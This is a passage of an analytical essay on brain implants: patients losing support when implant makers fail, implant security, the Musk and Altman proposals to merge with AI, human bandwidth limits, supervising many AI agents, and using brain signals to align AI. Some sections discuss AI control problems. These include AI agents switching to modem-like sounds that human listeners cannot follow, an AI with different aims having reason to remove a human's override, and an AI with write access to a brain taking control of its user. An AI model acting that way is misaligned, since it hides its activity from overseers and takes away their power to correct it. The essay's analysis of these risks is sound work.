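NeuroVista spent $70 million on the technology and the trial, then failed to find new investors. The Star-Telegram recounts that Cook told *Nature* investors were uneasy about a product that required brain surgery. In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her that the implant would have to come out. She tried to buy it, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. She was the last person in the trial to give hers up.

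Leggett's seizures came back. She grieved for the implant and said she felt she had left something behind. Nobody offered her counselling, and two years passed before Gilbert phoned to ask how she was. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) follows her case over six years. It argues that she had gained new abilities to act through the implant, and that removing it did her lasting harm and may have infringed her rights. Marcello Ienca compares the removal to taking out an organ without consent. If there is evidence that a device has become part of the person, he would allow its removal against the patient's wishes only when medically necessary.

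The comparison has a weakness, because an organ doesn't need a company to maintain it. The implant's battery lasted three years, so it would have run down around November 2013. If Leggett had kept the implant, she would have had less than another year of warnings, then a dead device in her head and chest that could become infected or break. A right to refuse removal would not have kept the implant working, which was what she wanted. Keeping it working would have taken money set aside before the trial, or another company willing to replace the battery.

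NeuroVista had enormous power over Leggett because her independence depended on its investors, even though it had no wish to control her and gained nothing from taking the implant away. No software fault or change of policy was involved, and a kinder company with as little money would have had to do much the same.

Leggett was free of seizures again when the New Yorker's writer visited her in January 2020. She had learned to recognise a "funny, flip-floppy feeling" that comes before a seizure, and she usually takes a pill when she notices it. She isn't always sure about the feeling and sometimes asks her husband. She thinks the implant made it possible to learn this, because frequent seizures had left her too confused to notice the signs, and she would accept another implant. She seems to have kept a skill she gained while relying on a machine, whereas endoscopists who relied on an AI got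 worse at working without it.

### Retinal implants without a company behind them

Second Sight Medical Products, a Californian company, sold an implant called the Argus II that gave users a crude form of sight they could not get elsewhere. A camera on a pair of glasses sent pictures to electrodes on the retina, which stimulated the remaining cells so that the user saw patches of light and dark. The FDA allowed the implant's sale in 2013 under an exemption for rare conditions, and more than 350 people worldwide received one, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*.

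Sales were disappointing, and Second Sight stopped making the implant in 2019. In March 2020 it announced it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees, as Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants* reports. Second Sight's website had promised users hardware and software upgrades. They now had to either keep an implant that nobody would repair or have surgery to remove it.

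The users' situation became widely known in February 2022, when IEEE Spectrum published an investigation. Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* retells some of the stories. Barbara Campbell had used her implant for four years when, while changing trains in a New York subway station, she heard three beeps and it shut down. Terry Byland, the only person with a Second Sight implant in each eye, had tested the technology for the company and spoken to the press on its behalf. In 2020 he learned second-hand that the company had abandoned the implants. His own were still working, but he didn't know how long they would last.

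Any implant can break, even if its maker is thriving. When Noland Arbaugh lost control of his cursor, Neuralink's engineers restored it. Argus II users lost access to engineers who could make such repairs. The company behind Argus II later acknowledged that layoffs had made it harder to support them, MedTech Dive reported in March 2025.

Second Sight merged with another business in 2022 to form Vivani Medical, which was mainly interested in a weight-loss implant. Cortigent, the part that inherited the vision technology, had seven employees at the end of 2024. It has concentrated on Orion, an implant that stimulates the brain's visual area instead of the eye. Three of the six people who received Orion in a trial asked to have it removed. *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, 2026) reports that Vivani agreed in August 2026 to merge Cortigent into ClearOne, a former maker of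 conferencing equipment that had sold off its products. The plan was to raise $10 million to $15 million, but Koff thinks bringing Orion to market could take ten times as much.

Researchers at the University of Basel and elsewhere call this problem "neuroabandonment". Users of an Autonomic Technologies implant also lost support, according to the University of Basel. Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026) write that trial participants routinely lose access to maintenance and replacement parts when a study ends. They argue for a guarantee of continued access, which would be a matter for law.

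### Who decides what an implant may write

With a warning light, the patient still judges the warning, but an implant that stimulates can affect her judgement. Somebody has to decide where the electrodes go, what activity triggers the current and what counts as a good result, and the patient can agree to these choices before surgery. Once the current is on, however, she has to assess its effects with the brain it is affecting. If it made her less cautious, she might also worry less about that change. On this argument, whoever designs the implant decides what stimulation it may deliver, and the patient, who has the most reason to object, may not notice that anything is wrong.

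Some evidence supports the last step. *Becoming more oneself?* cites research in which relatives of people with Parkinson's disease thought the patients showed less forethought after deep brain stimulation, while the patients rated themselves unchanged. *Losing Meaning* also notes that some patients deny changes that their families and carers report. The families aren't necessarily right. A husband who has made all the decisions for ten years may describe his wife's recovered confidence as a change for the worse.

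People can also mistake a machine's actions for their own. *Consent in flux* describes interviews with nine users of brain-computer interfaces. Some blamed themselves when the system made an error, and one described getting "cross with myself" for not concentrating. These users knew they had given a command, whereas a patient who can't feel a pulse from her implant has even less reason to suspect that it changed her mood.

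Suppose an insurer pays for a depression implant and asks the clinic to tune it until patients return to work. A woman who had been planning to leave a miserable job now finds it bearable and stays. She would probably say she had changed her mind, and she might be right. Nobody has reported an implant being used this way, and drugs for depression raise some of the same doubts. But a closed-loop implant can adjust its stimulation from minute to minute, and a supplier could change the implant's target without giving the patient anything new to take.

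Letting other people overrule the patient has dangers too. In 2013 a woman who had received an implant in a trial of deep brain stimulation for depression wrote to Gilbert about it. She had become suicidal after surgery and no longer felt like herself. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant, but she refused because she thought it might still help. They told her she was not competent to decide. Her long emails seemed perfectly rational to Gilbert, who thought that removal would arguably violate her rights. The implant might have affected her judgement, which would make her refusal suspect, but a patient has no way to refuse if doctors can treat any refusal as a symptom.

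As a safeguard, patients could write down before surgery which changes they would not accept, and name someone who could ask for a review. Doctors could also compare the patient's choices with stimulation on and off, if pausing it is safe. Neither is perfect, since a patient who feels restored may reasonably reject the wishes she had when she was depressed. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* argues against implants for healthy people until researchers understand their effects on the mind. That would avoid the hardest cases without keeping treatment from anyone who is ill.

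No device can insert a chosen belief or thought, because present stimulators are far too crude. A typical stimulator has a handful of electrodes, each affecting many brain cells at once, and its settings control only where, when, how fast and how strongly it pulses. These pulses can calm a tremor, interrupt a seizure, produce a flash of light or shift a mood. A belief, such as that a certain politician is honest, depends on connections among cells across the brain that nobody knows how to identify or create.

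A change of mood can still affect what someone believes. After an experimental implant eased her severe depression, a woman named Sarah told Science News that "my lens on the world changed" (*A custom brain implant lifted a woman's severe depression*). She may well have reached new opinions about her life once she felt better, though the implant didn't supply them.

### Security

Doctors adjust many implants by radio, and an intruder might try to use the same connection to read a patient's brain recordings, change or stop the stimulation, or drain the battery. A fault or break-in at the supplier could affect many patients at once. Manufacturers can reduce these risks by encrypting the signals, requiring the doctor's controller to be close to the patient's body, and building in a maximum current that no command can exceed.

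Tight security can be dangerous. If a patient collapses abroad, a doctor who has never met her may need to switch the stimulator off quickly. A magnet that pauses stimulation helps because it needs no password and works only at very close range.

*What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* asks whether the state should let companies sell implants without security controls to people who hope to merge with machines. Adults can take risks with their own minds, but an intruder who altered one person's behaviour could endanger others. Patients whose supplier has closed no longer have a choice about security. If someone discovers a flaw in their implant's software, there may be nobody left to fix it.

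## The proposal to keep pace with AI through a faster brain connection

Most people with a brain implant got it to treat an illness or regain a lost ability. Some technologists think healthy people will want one too, because they expect AI to become more capable than any unaided human. They hope a fast enough connection between brain and computer would let people keep up with AI and perhaps stay in charge of it. If they are right, such a connection would give humanity collective control over AI that it could not get otherwise.

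### What Musk, Altman and Phoenix propose

Musk made the best-known version of the argument at a summit in Dubai in February 2017. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2017), he said a high-bandwidth interface to the brain would help people and machines form a symbiosis, which "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The usefulness problem is that people may have nothing left to contribute once AI does everything better. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) collects dozens of definitions of the control problem and summarizes them as the question of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence.

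Musk saw speed as the obstacle, particularly the speed of output from the brain. He said computers can communicate at a trillion bits a second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk*.

Sam Altman gave a different reason in his December 2017 essay "The Merge". He expected conflict if people and machines both wanted to be the dominant species, and thought merging was probably the best outcome available. Otherwise, people might be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman's merger did not require a fast link. He wrote that it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot, and that phones and social media had already started it. Hudson (2017) replied the same day that Altman's idea "assumes the machines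 will want to bring us with them".

D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, told the 2026 TED conference in Vancouver that competition will push people to integrate with it. He said a colleague will get a brain chip first, and you will hold out for a while, as you did with the smartphone. "But eventually, you won't," he said (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). He also said, "Mergers that succeed leave descendants. Mergers that fail leave fossils," as Benson (2026) recalls in *Reporting back from TED 2026*.

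According to TED's summary of the talk *Why humans should merge with AI*, Phoenix draws on evolutionary biology and wants people to "eat the AI". The phrase brings to mind the bacterium that one of our single-celled ancestors swallowed, which became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies its energy. But a mitochondrion cannot survive outside the one cell it lives in, whereas an AI model runs on its supplier's servers, works for millions of people at once, and would keep running without any one of them.

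Put together, the proposal has five premises:

1. AI will become much more capable than unaided people.
2. The slow connection between brains and computers is the main thing that stops people from keeping up.
3. Engineers can make the connection much faster, and people will accept it.
4. People with a fast connection will keep up as AI goes on improving.
5. People who keep up with AI can control it.

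Musk relies mainly on the premise about slow connections, while Phoenix's talk is mostly about why people would accept faster ones. Neither gives much support to the last premise, the one that matters for collective control.

### Merge Labs

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which shares its name with his essay. The company announced its first large investment on 15 January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of $252 million for this seed round, the first stage of a start-up's funding. The Financial Times had reported in August 2025 that Altman would not invest his own money.

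The company wants to send and receive information by ultrasound and connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, without implants in brain tissue. It grew out of Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit research group that built a system for imaging the brain with ultrasound. Ultrasound can reach deeper than electrodes and cover more of the brain. However, ultrasound imaging usually detects brain activity through changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons' firing by a second or more. That is slow for a company promising more bandwidth, and may be one reason it wants to use molecules that attach to neurons.

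SiliconANGLE's report mentions no results from human users and no measured information rate, so the funding shows only that investors think the approach is worth trying. Neuralink, by comparison, has released figures for its participants, though mostly without peer review.

Merge Labs also plans an "AI operating system" to interpret noisy brain signals, and OpenAI has said it will help build the underlying models. This complicates the argument about control, because people who relied on a brain link to keep OpenAI's most advanced systems in check would be sending their instructions through software that OpenAI helped to make. A fault in that software, or a decision by its supplier, could change the instructions before they arrived.

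### Does a slow connection hold people back?

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed almost a century of measurements and reached the same figure as Musk, ten bits a second. Musk attributes people's slow communication to their fingers, but Zheng and Meister think the mind itself is slow.

The basic example in "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. With five characters to a word, that is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so she types about ten bits a second. She can't type random letters as fast, which suggests that she relies on this predictability.

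By the same method, the Neuralink participant who reached 75 words a minute with a speech implant was sending about 7.5 bits a second, counting six characters to a word including the space, or 6.25 with Zheng and Meister's five. Either figure is already well over half the typist's rate.

To test whether the body is the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, and needed slightly longer to make the moves. If his hands were much slower than his brain, studying the cube should have taken a small fraction of the time he spent on the moves.

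| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits, world record | 5 |
| Using a speech implant at 75 words a minute | 6 to 7.5 |
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to narration at 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards, world record | 18 |
| Reading | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, counted by sounds | 39 |

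All the rates except the implant's come from Zheng and Meister, and several are well above ten bits a second. The rates vary partly because they are counted in different ways. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a comparison of animal communication and human speech, gives about 39 bits a second for speech at the level of sounds but about 13 at the level of words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes such estimates as accurate to about a factor of ten.

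That uncertainty makes little difference to Musk's comparison. At a trillion bits a second, computers would be 100 billion times faster than people at ten bits a second, and still 20 billion times faster if people could manage 50. Zheng and Meister call the belief that our inner life runs much faster than our speech "the Musk illusion", and suggest that he could use a telephone instead of an implant.

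Sending information into the brain faster looks even less promising. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can already transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and a typist uses about ten of them. A faster connection would give people more information when they already can't use most of what they receive.

People with working hands might also lose speed by switching to a brain-computer interface (BCI). In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, BCI users reached less than 0.5 bits per second, compared with about five or six with a mouse. Even Neuralink's best reported rates only match those of a mouse.

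### Replies to the ten-bit estimate

One objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told the New York Times that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from tripping would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", according to New Savanna (2024), which reproduces part of the article. His objection doesn't help Musk much, because people have to direct an AI consciously, and the signals that keep them balanced wouldn't show it what they want.

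In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts that people make decisions slowly but defends high data rates for other reasons. He works for Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in high data rates. He compares an implant to a police speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the number itself takes up very little data. Similarly, an implant may have to record an enormous amount of brain activity to find out which word someone is trying to say.

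Angle also thinks that a rate based on decisions leaves out much of what people value. He imagines a fairground game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and into the right hoop for a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, which a paralysed player could send to a robot. The robot would score the points, but the player would miss the fun of throwing. This is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost movement or sight, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will keep up with AI. Angle says that the estimate undermines stories about escaping the limits of the body.

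It is less certain whether the brain contains a faster stream of thought that no natural movement can express. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out that all the existing measurements come from people using their bodies, so they can't rule this out. But Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". Nobody knows why the limit exists, so nobody can be sure it is permanent. But the proposal needs evidence that engineers can lift the limit, and so far they have only brought people who had lost speech or movement closer to it.

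Jiang expects better implants to bring real gains at first, then diminishing ones. He distinguishes three things: the signals an implant records, the brain states software can recognise in those signals, and the message the user has chosen and confirmed. Adding electrodes increases the first two much more easily than the third. The extra electrodes might reveal that the user is tired, is attracted to one option, or is about to say a word but will then decide against it.

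An implant could therefore send far more than ten bits a second from a person's brain, but most of it would be information about her that she had not decided to send. An AI could use this information to guess what she wanted. The implant's supplier could also use it to gain power over her, even though it was meant to help her control the AI.

### Supervising a hundred agents

Even if a faster link let people give instructions more quickly, they would still need to know what AI agents were doing in order to control them. If 100 agents each write 50 words a minute about their work, they produce 5,000 words a minute. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 5 per cent of that. Keeping up with all of it would require reading 20 times as fast or dividing the work among 20 people.

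A direct link to her brain would not solve this, because her eyes already deliver text faster than she can understand it. The link would help only if it also sped up her understanding. Judging the work may be slower than reading about it. Wu, Dufford and colleagues estimated in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016) that people can handle only 3 to 4 bits a second when they must select what matters and ignore the rest.

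She could read a random 5 per cent of the messages instead. If an agent makes the same mistake in 45 separate messages, she has a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them, since 1 − 0.95⁴⁵ is about 0.9. If it does one disastrous thing and mentions it in only one message, her chance of seeing it is 5 per cent. She could also ask another AI to summarise everything, but she would then depend on that AI to notice what was important and report it honestly. Or she could approve only the irreversible steps, as the user of a speech implant might do with his agent. That would take very little bandwidth if those steps were rare.

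Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, offers a way to work out how much a faster link would help. He divides the hours of human work that an agent saves by the hours a person spends on it:

leverage = work saved / (planning + interruptions + review)

Suppose an agent saves its user ten hours of work, and she spends 12 minutes explaining the task, 8 answering its questions and 40 checking the result. She saves ten hours for the one she spends, a leverage of 10. A brain link that halved her explaining time would raise the leverage only to about 11, while halving her checking time would raise it to 15. Loosmore sees much more room for improvement in what agents show people, for example through diagrams, than in how fast people can give instructions.

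He also expects the time people spend on review to approach zero as automated checks take over. This is ideal for productivity, but the user would know less about what the agent had done. Leverage, the amount of work the user gets out of each hour, would rise even if the user stopped noticing the agent's mistakes.

The proposal assumes that the agents write in a language people can read. Xie and Alanwar describe a hackathon demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents began talking in English, confirmed that they were both AIs, and switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. The switch made sense because machines don't need to talk at a human pace. But a supervisor who understood speech ten times as fast would still have understood none of it. A rule that agents must communicate in readable language might help her more than an implant.

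### The human part as a bottleneck

Even a link that worked well might not help for long. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that merging with computers would be pointless because a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain. The biological part of the hybrid would become insignificant, and the whole would hardly differ from a pure AI. Yampolskiy has similarly objected that the human would contribute less and less and eventually get in the way.

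If a project needs one hour of human decisions and nine hours of work by an AI, a competitor who cuts out the human finishes in nine hours instead of ten. The hour saved may not be worth the risk. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, its share of the work takes 5.4 minutes. The project then takes 65.4 minutes with the human and 5.4 without, so the competitor finishes in about a twelfth of the time. A brain link that halves the human's hour cuts the total to 35.4 minutes, which is still more than six times as long as the competitor takes. The temptation to leave people out therefore grows as AI improves, and a one-off improvement in the link only delays it.

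Zheng and Meister expect something similar on the roads, which people designed for drivers who think at ten bits a second. Once humans no longer drive, engineers could rebuild the roads for machines that think much faster. People would then be wise to keep off them, as snails should keep off motorways.

The objection is weaker when the person spends that hour providing something the AI can't. Loosmore argues that planning time can never fall to zero, because each task contains something new that only the person who wants it done can explain. A company that removed every human decision might quickly build a product nobody had asked for. But a person can usually explain what she wants in a few sentences, without an implant.

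Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who has argued for decades that people will merge with machines, conceded much of this in a 2001 reply to Stephen Hawking. He supported connecting brains directly to computers but thought it would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades. Fortune (2026) reports that in September he joined Subsense, a Californian start-up that wants to make such connections using nanoparticles taken in through the nose. Kurzweil doesn't see the eventual dominance of the machine part as a defeat because he would count the result as human, but someone who wants today's kind of people to remain in control has less reason to be satisfied.

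In a 2015 survey of responses to AI risk, Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested that the effect on a person depends on how engineers extend the brain. An extension built like the brain and integrated gradually might leave her roughly human with her values intact, while a connection to very different software could change how she thinks and what she wants. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued in 1992 that people could compete with advanced machines only by becoming very unlike humans.

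The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that someone who replaced more and more of their brain to keep up with AI would survive. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues that nobody knows whether computer components can be conscious, and that a mind may not be able to move from a brain to a machine. Such a person might therefore end their life without realising it. Schneider's warning applies to the radical merger that people might need if simpler implants left them too slow to keep up, but not to an implant that moves a cursor, because that leaves the user's mind where it was. People could avoid the risk by keeping their brains largely as they are, but they would then fall behind.

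### Competitive pressure to adopt

Phoenix could reply that people will adopt the technology whether or not philosophers approve. Suppose two equally good analysts are competing for one promotion, so each has a 50 per cent chance. If only one gets a brain link and it makes her better at the job, her chance might rise to 80 per cent. Her rival then has a strong reason to get one too. Once both have had the operation, each has a 50 per cent chance again.

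The analysts' employer benefits from better analysis, but the example shows that everyone might adopt a technology even though none of them gains an advantage over the others. Consent could also mean little, because an analyst who refuses an implant keeps control over her own brain but may lose her career. One who accepts may not be able to change her mind after a few years, because removing an implant, unlike replacing a phone, requires surgery.

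This pressure depends on the link giving healthy people a real advantage, and none does yet. Phoenix's comparison with smartphones leaves out this difference, since early smartphones did things that earlier phones couldn't. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) observes that people who want to push past human limits almost always talk about it as fate. This can add to the pressure, because a worker who believes that everyone will eventually have a chip has less reason to ask for rules against employers requiring one.

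Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on keeping AI under human control, raises a more basic objection in *Human Compatible* (2019). If people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, he writes, they have probably made a mistake somewhere along the way. His objection would still apply to Merge Labs, which hopes to avoid implants in brain tissue, because people decide what AI to build and could choose systems they can control without changing themselves.

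Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that limiting AI development would take unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and that people will probably take their chances instead. It concludes that humanity will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world without a closer fusion of people and machines. Even if it is right about the politics, this conclusion doesn't follow, because the difficulty of limiting AI makes other protections more valuable but doesn't make any particular one work.

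### Buying time

The best argument for a faster link is more modest than Musk's. The link could help people through a dangerous period even if it couldn't match AI forever. How long it would help depends on how fast the amount of AI work to supervise grows. If people become k times as fast at supervising, and the work keeps doubling, the gain lasts for log₂ k doublings. A supervisor who learns to read twice as fast gains one doubling, so if the work doubles every year, she is back to seeing 5 per cent of the agents' output after a year. Someone who went from ten bits a second to 50 would gain 2.3 doublings.

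A year or two could be valuable if people used it well, and the other serious reply is that enhanced people might do better research on AI safety. Unlike supervision, research doesn't have to keep pace with AI indefinitely, because a method for making AI systems reliably correctable could keep working after its inventors had fallen behind. Only a few researchers would need the link, and even a small improvement in their work might matter a great deal.

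It is uncertain whether a faster link would improve safety researchers' work. A researcher stuck on a proof usually lacks an idea rather than a quicker way to write one down. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A device that let people follow several lines of thought at once would be a breakthrough, but nobody knows how to build one. A safety researcher can already consult an AI on a screen without surgery. Any device that did improve research would also help the people making AI more powerful, and they have more money to spend on it.

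The link may also arrive too late to help if AI advances as fast as Musk and Altman expect. Neuralink's pivotal trial is for people with ALS, and a device for healthy people would have to meet a much stricter standard because they have no illness that would justify the risks of surgery.

### More capable, level with AI, or in control

Supporters of the proposal tend to argue that a link would make people more capable, so they would keep up with AI and therefore control it. Neither conclusion follows from the claim before it. Keeping up with AI isn't even necessary for controlling it, as the technician in the table shows.

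| Person | More capable than before? | Keeps up with AI? | Controls AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man who has lost his speech and uses an implant to direct an agent | Yes | No | Only his own agent, and only if he can check and stop it |
| An enhanced engineer who thinks as fast as an advanced AI that another company runs | Yes | Yes | No, because she has no access to it |
| An ordinary technician who can cut the power to a data centre | No | No | Partly, unless the AI can run elsewhere or stop him |

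People often control things that outperform them, as when a passenger pulls the emergency brake on a train. The brake works because engineers built it into the train and because the train has no plans of its own. An advanced AI might have plans and might resist, which would make control much harder. Yampolskiy notes that researchers divide control methods into limiting what an AI can do and shaping its goals, and that they generally regard limits as temporary. A faster link between a person and an AI does neither. It could help the person notice a problem sooner, but she would still need an effective way to stop the AI.

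Control by some people is also different from collective control. If a link let its users direct advanced AI, but only a few hundred executives and officials had one, they would have solved the control problem only for themselves. Everyone else would depend on what those few hundred wanted, and might find them as hard to correct as the AI.

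## Proposals to align AI through neural data or integration with people

People would have less need to keep pace with an AI system that pursued their aims. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what people intend, and some researchers hope that brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) can help achieve it. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the blogger niplav looked for a full account of how this would work and couldn't find one.

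### Three routes from brain interfaces to safer AI

niplav cites another post that sorts the possibilities into three routes. Brain interfaces could enhance people's thinking so that they solve the problem themselves, merge people with AI systems, or supply data from the brain that helps engineers align an AI.

Enhancing people's intelligence may not be enough. If unaligned AI threatens everyone, niplav argues, then many very intelligent people are already building something they would regret on reflection. They may lack wisdom more than intelligence, and nobody knows how an implant could add wisdom.

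Merging is harder to assess because its supporters rarely explain what it means. In one version niplav considers, people would do the long-term planning and the AI would handle the short-term steps, since harmful aims may be most likely to appear in long-term plans. In another, a person could overrule the AI's decisions through the link, but an AI with different aims would have a reason to remove that power. A comment on the post quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that this route "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with" (AGI is AI with broadly human-level abilities), in which case people wouldn't need the merger to make the AI safe.

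Collecting data from the brain is less risky because it only requires reading. niplav warns that an unaligned AI able to write to someone's brain might take control of that person. An AI with read-only access could not do this, though it would learn about human psychology faster.

### How a brain signal can train an AI

To teach an AI from brain activity, engineers need a signal to record, a label for what the signal means, and a rule for changing the AI's behaviour in response.

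One common signal is the error-related potential, a brief change in the brain's electrical activity when a person perceives a mistake, which scalp electrodes can detect. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that the signal is appealing because it arises automatically, so someone watching a robot can give feedback without interrupting the task. Engineers can show people correct and incorrect actions and train a decoder to tell the resulting recordings apart. The decoder then estimates the probability, p, that the person has just seen an error.

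The learning step uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the UCLA copilot. A simple version of the rule is:

reward = task reward − α × p

Here α sets how much the brain signal counts. Suppose a robot earns one point for putting a cup on a shelf and nothing before that. If it swings the cup towards the edge of the table, with p at 0.8 and α at 0.3, it immediately loses 0.24 points. Without the brain signal, it would learn nothing until it finished or failed the task.

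*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) tested this kind of reward on a simulated or robotic manipulation task with obstacles. The average success rate was 22 per cent without brain signals and 37 per cent when α was 0.3, but only 14 per cent when α was 0.5. Results at the best setting varied by plus or minus 45 percentage points, so the improvement is weak evidence that brain signals help. The best of five settings would also tend to look good partly by luck.

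An involuntary signal saves effort, but people can't choose what they teach with it. Someone may react to a movement that is unusual but correct, and the AI would learn to avoid it. With a button, they could think first and decide not to press it.

### Two experiments from 2026

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used a slower signal, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light into the head to measure changes in blood flow. They took existing recordings from 21 people aged 19 to 27 who had watched a simulated robot pick up and place a cube, steered it themselves, or both. When people were only watching, the robot made a poor move about half of the time. A decoder from the group's earlier *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) estimated from the recordings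 how good each move was, and the researchers used these estimates to help train a new robot agent.

The agent learned by estimating how much reward each move would eventually bring. Using the brain signal to adjust those estimates improved its success rate most. Adjusting the reward itself, as in the cup example, made little or no difference. The gains shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, which suggests that they came from the decoded signal. But each result averaged only five training runs, and the brain data helped only when the agent received it early in training.

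For alignment, how the moves were labeled matters more than these gains. A move was labeled "good" if it was close to what an already well-trained robot would have done, regardless of what the person watching thought of it. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A participant might have preferred a slower, gentler robot, but the labels did not take her preference into account. The agent got better at a task that engineers could already specify, and the experiment did not test whether it could learn something that only the participants knew.

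*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used people's own judgements instead. Ten healthy volunteers each looked at 130 images paired with text prompts while 64 electrodes recorded their brain activity. They pressed a button to say whether each image satisfied them. The best decoder predicted their answers with 81 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. It used only activity recorded up to 0.3 seconds before the button press, to avoid picking up the hand movement.

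When the complete system decodes a person's response as "unsatisfied", an AI model rewrites the prompt and produces another image. Zhang and colleagues report that this increased people's satisfaction on average. The system does not train the AI, because the model's parameters never change.

A yes-or-no answer decoded with 81 per cent accuracy conveys about 0.3 bits of information, while a reliable button press conveys one bit, so the volunteers would have done better with a button. Decoding could help someone with ALS who can't press a button, but nobody in the experiment had ALS. The signal also doesn't show what is wrong with an image, so the AI has to guess what to change.

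Zhang and colleagues asked for each rating twice and excluded trials in which people changed their answer. This gave the decoder cleaner examples but removed the cases in which someone had reconsidered.

### Liking a choice and endorsing it

Suppose an AI chooses what a man watches after dinner. He is taking an accounting course and wants to pass. A decoder measures how much he likes each option at the time, and on Sunday he rates how much he endorses having spent his evenings that way. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

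| Option | Liking, from the brain signal | Endorsement on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Football clips | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Accounting lesson | 0.4 | 0.9 |

An AI that learned only from the brain signal would show him football every night. The decoder would have made no mistake, since he really does like the clips. The AI could combine the two scores:

total = (1 − w) × liking + w × endorsement

The clips win if w, the weight on his considered judgement, is below about 0.42, and the lesson wins if w is higher. Brain recordings can't determine what w should be, because how much Sunday's judgement should count against Tuesday's pleasure is a question about values. He may also want w to vary, for example after a terrible day at work.

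A better decoder might detect that a man feels guilty while watching football. But if his parents taught him to feel guilty whenever he rested, he might endorse resting once he thought about it. To train a decoder to recognise endorsement, researchers would first need to collect people's considered judgements as labels, and they could give those judgements to the AI directly. The brain signal might be more useful for deciding when to ask. If the man seems to enjoy something that conflicts with his stated goal, the AI could ask which he wants.

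*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a more ambitious proposal, which is to use machine learning to find "value spaces" in a very large collection of brain recordings and then use them to steer AI models. This could work without labels, but a pattern that appears when people think about honesty might represent honesty, fear of getting caught, or just a familiar word. niplav also doubts that the brain clearly separates its ultimate values from its habits and instrumental goals.

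*Neural computations for brain machine interface applications* (Kang, Khorasani and colleagues, 2023) suggests giving a BCI a model of how its user learns and makes decisions, which would help it work out what the user intends. That should help a robot arm reach for the right cup, but it would help less with the football clips, where the man's own aims conflict.

Even a perfect record of human values might not produce an aligned AI. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, niplav argued that the main difficulty is getting an AI to aim at a chosen goal at all, not getting it to understand human values. A con man, for example, can understand his victim's values very well and still cheat him. *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data* distinguishes alignment with human intentions from "brain alignment",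 which means adjusting a network so that it predicts brain activity better. Some researchers hope that brain alignment will make AI behave more reliably, but the earlier studies reviewed in the paper found modest improvements at best, on a handful of tasks.

### Regulating the person and the AI together

These methods treat the AI as separate from the person and correct it from outside. *AI as Part of Self*, a May 2026 position paper by Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, argues that this is the wrong approach because AI already influences what people notice and which options they consider before they begin to deliberate. A person who starts checking only when the AI's answer appears may therefore be too late.

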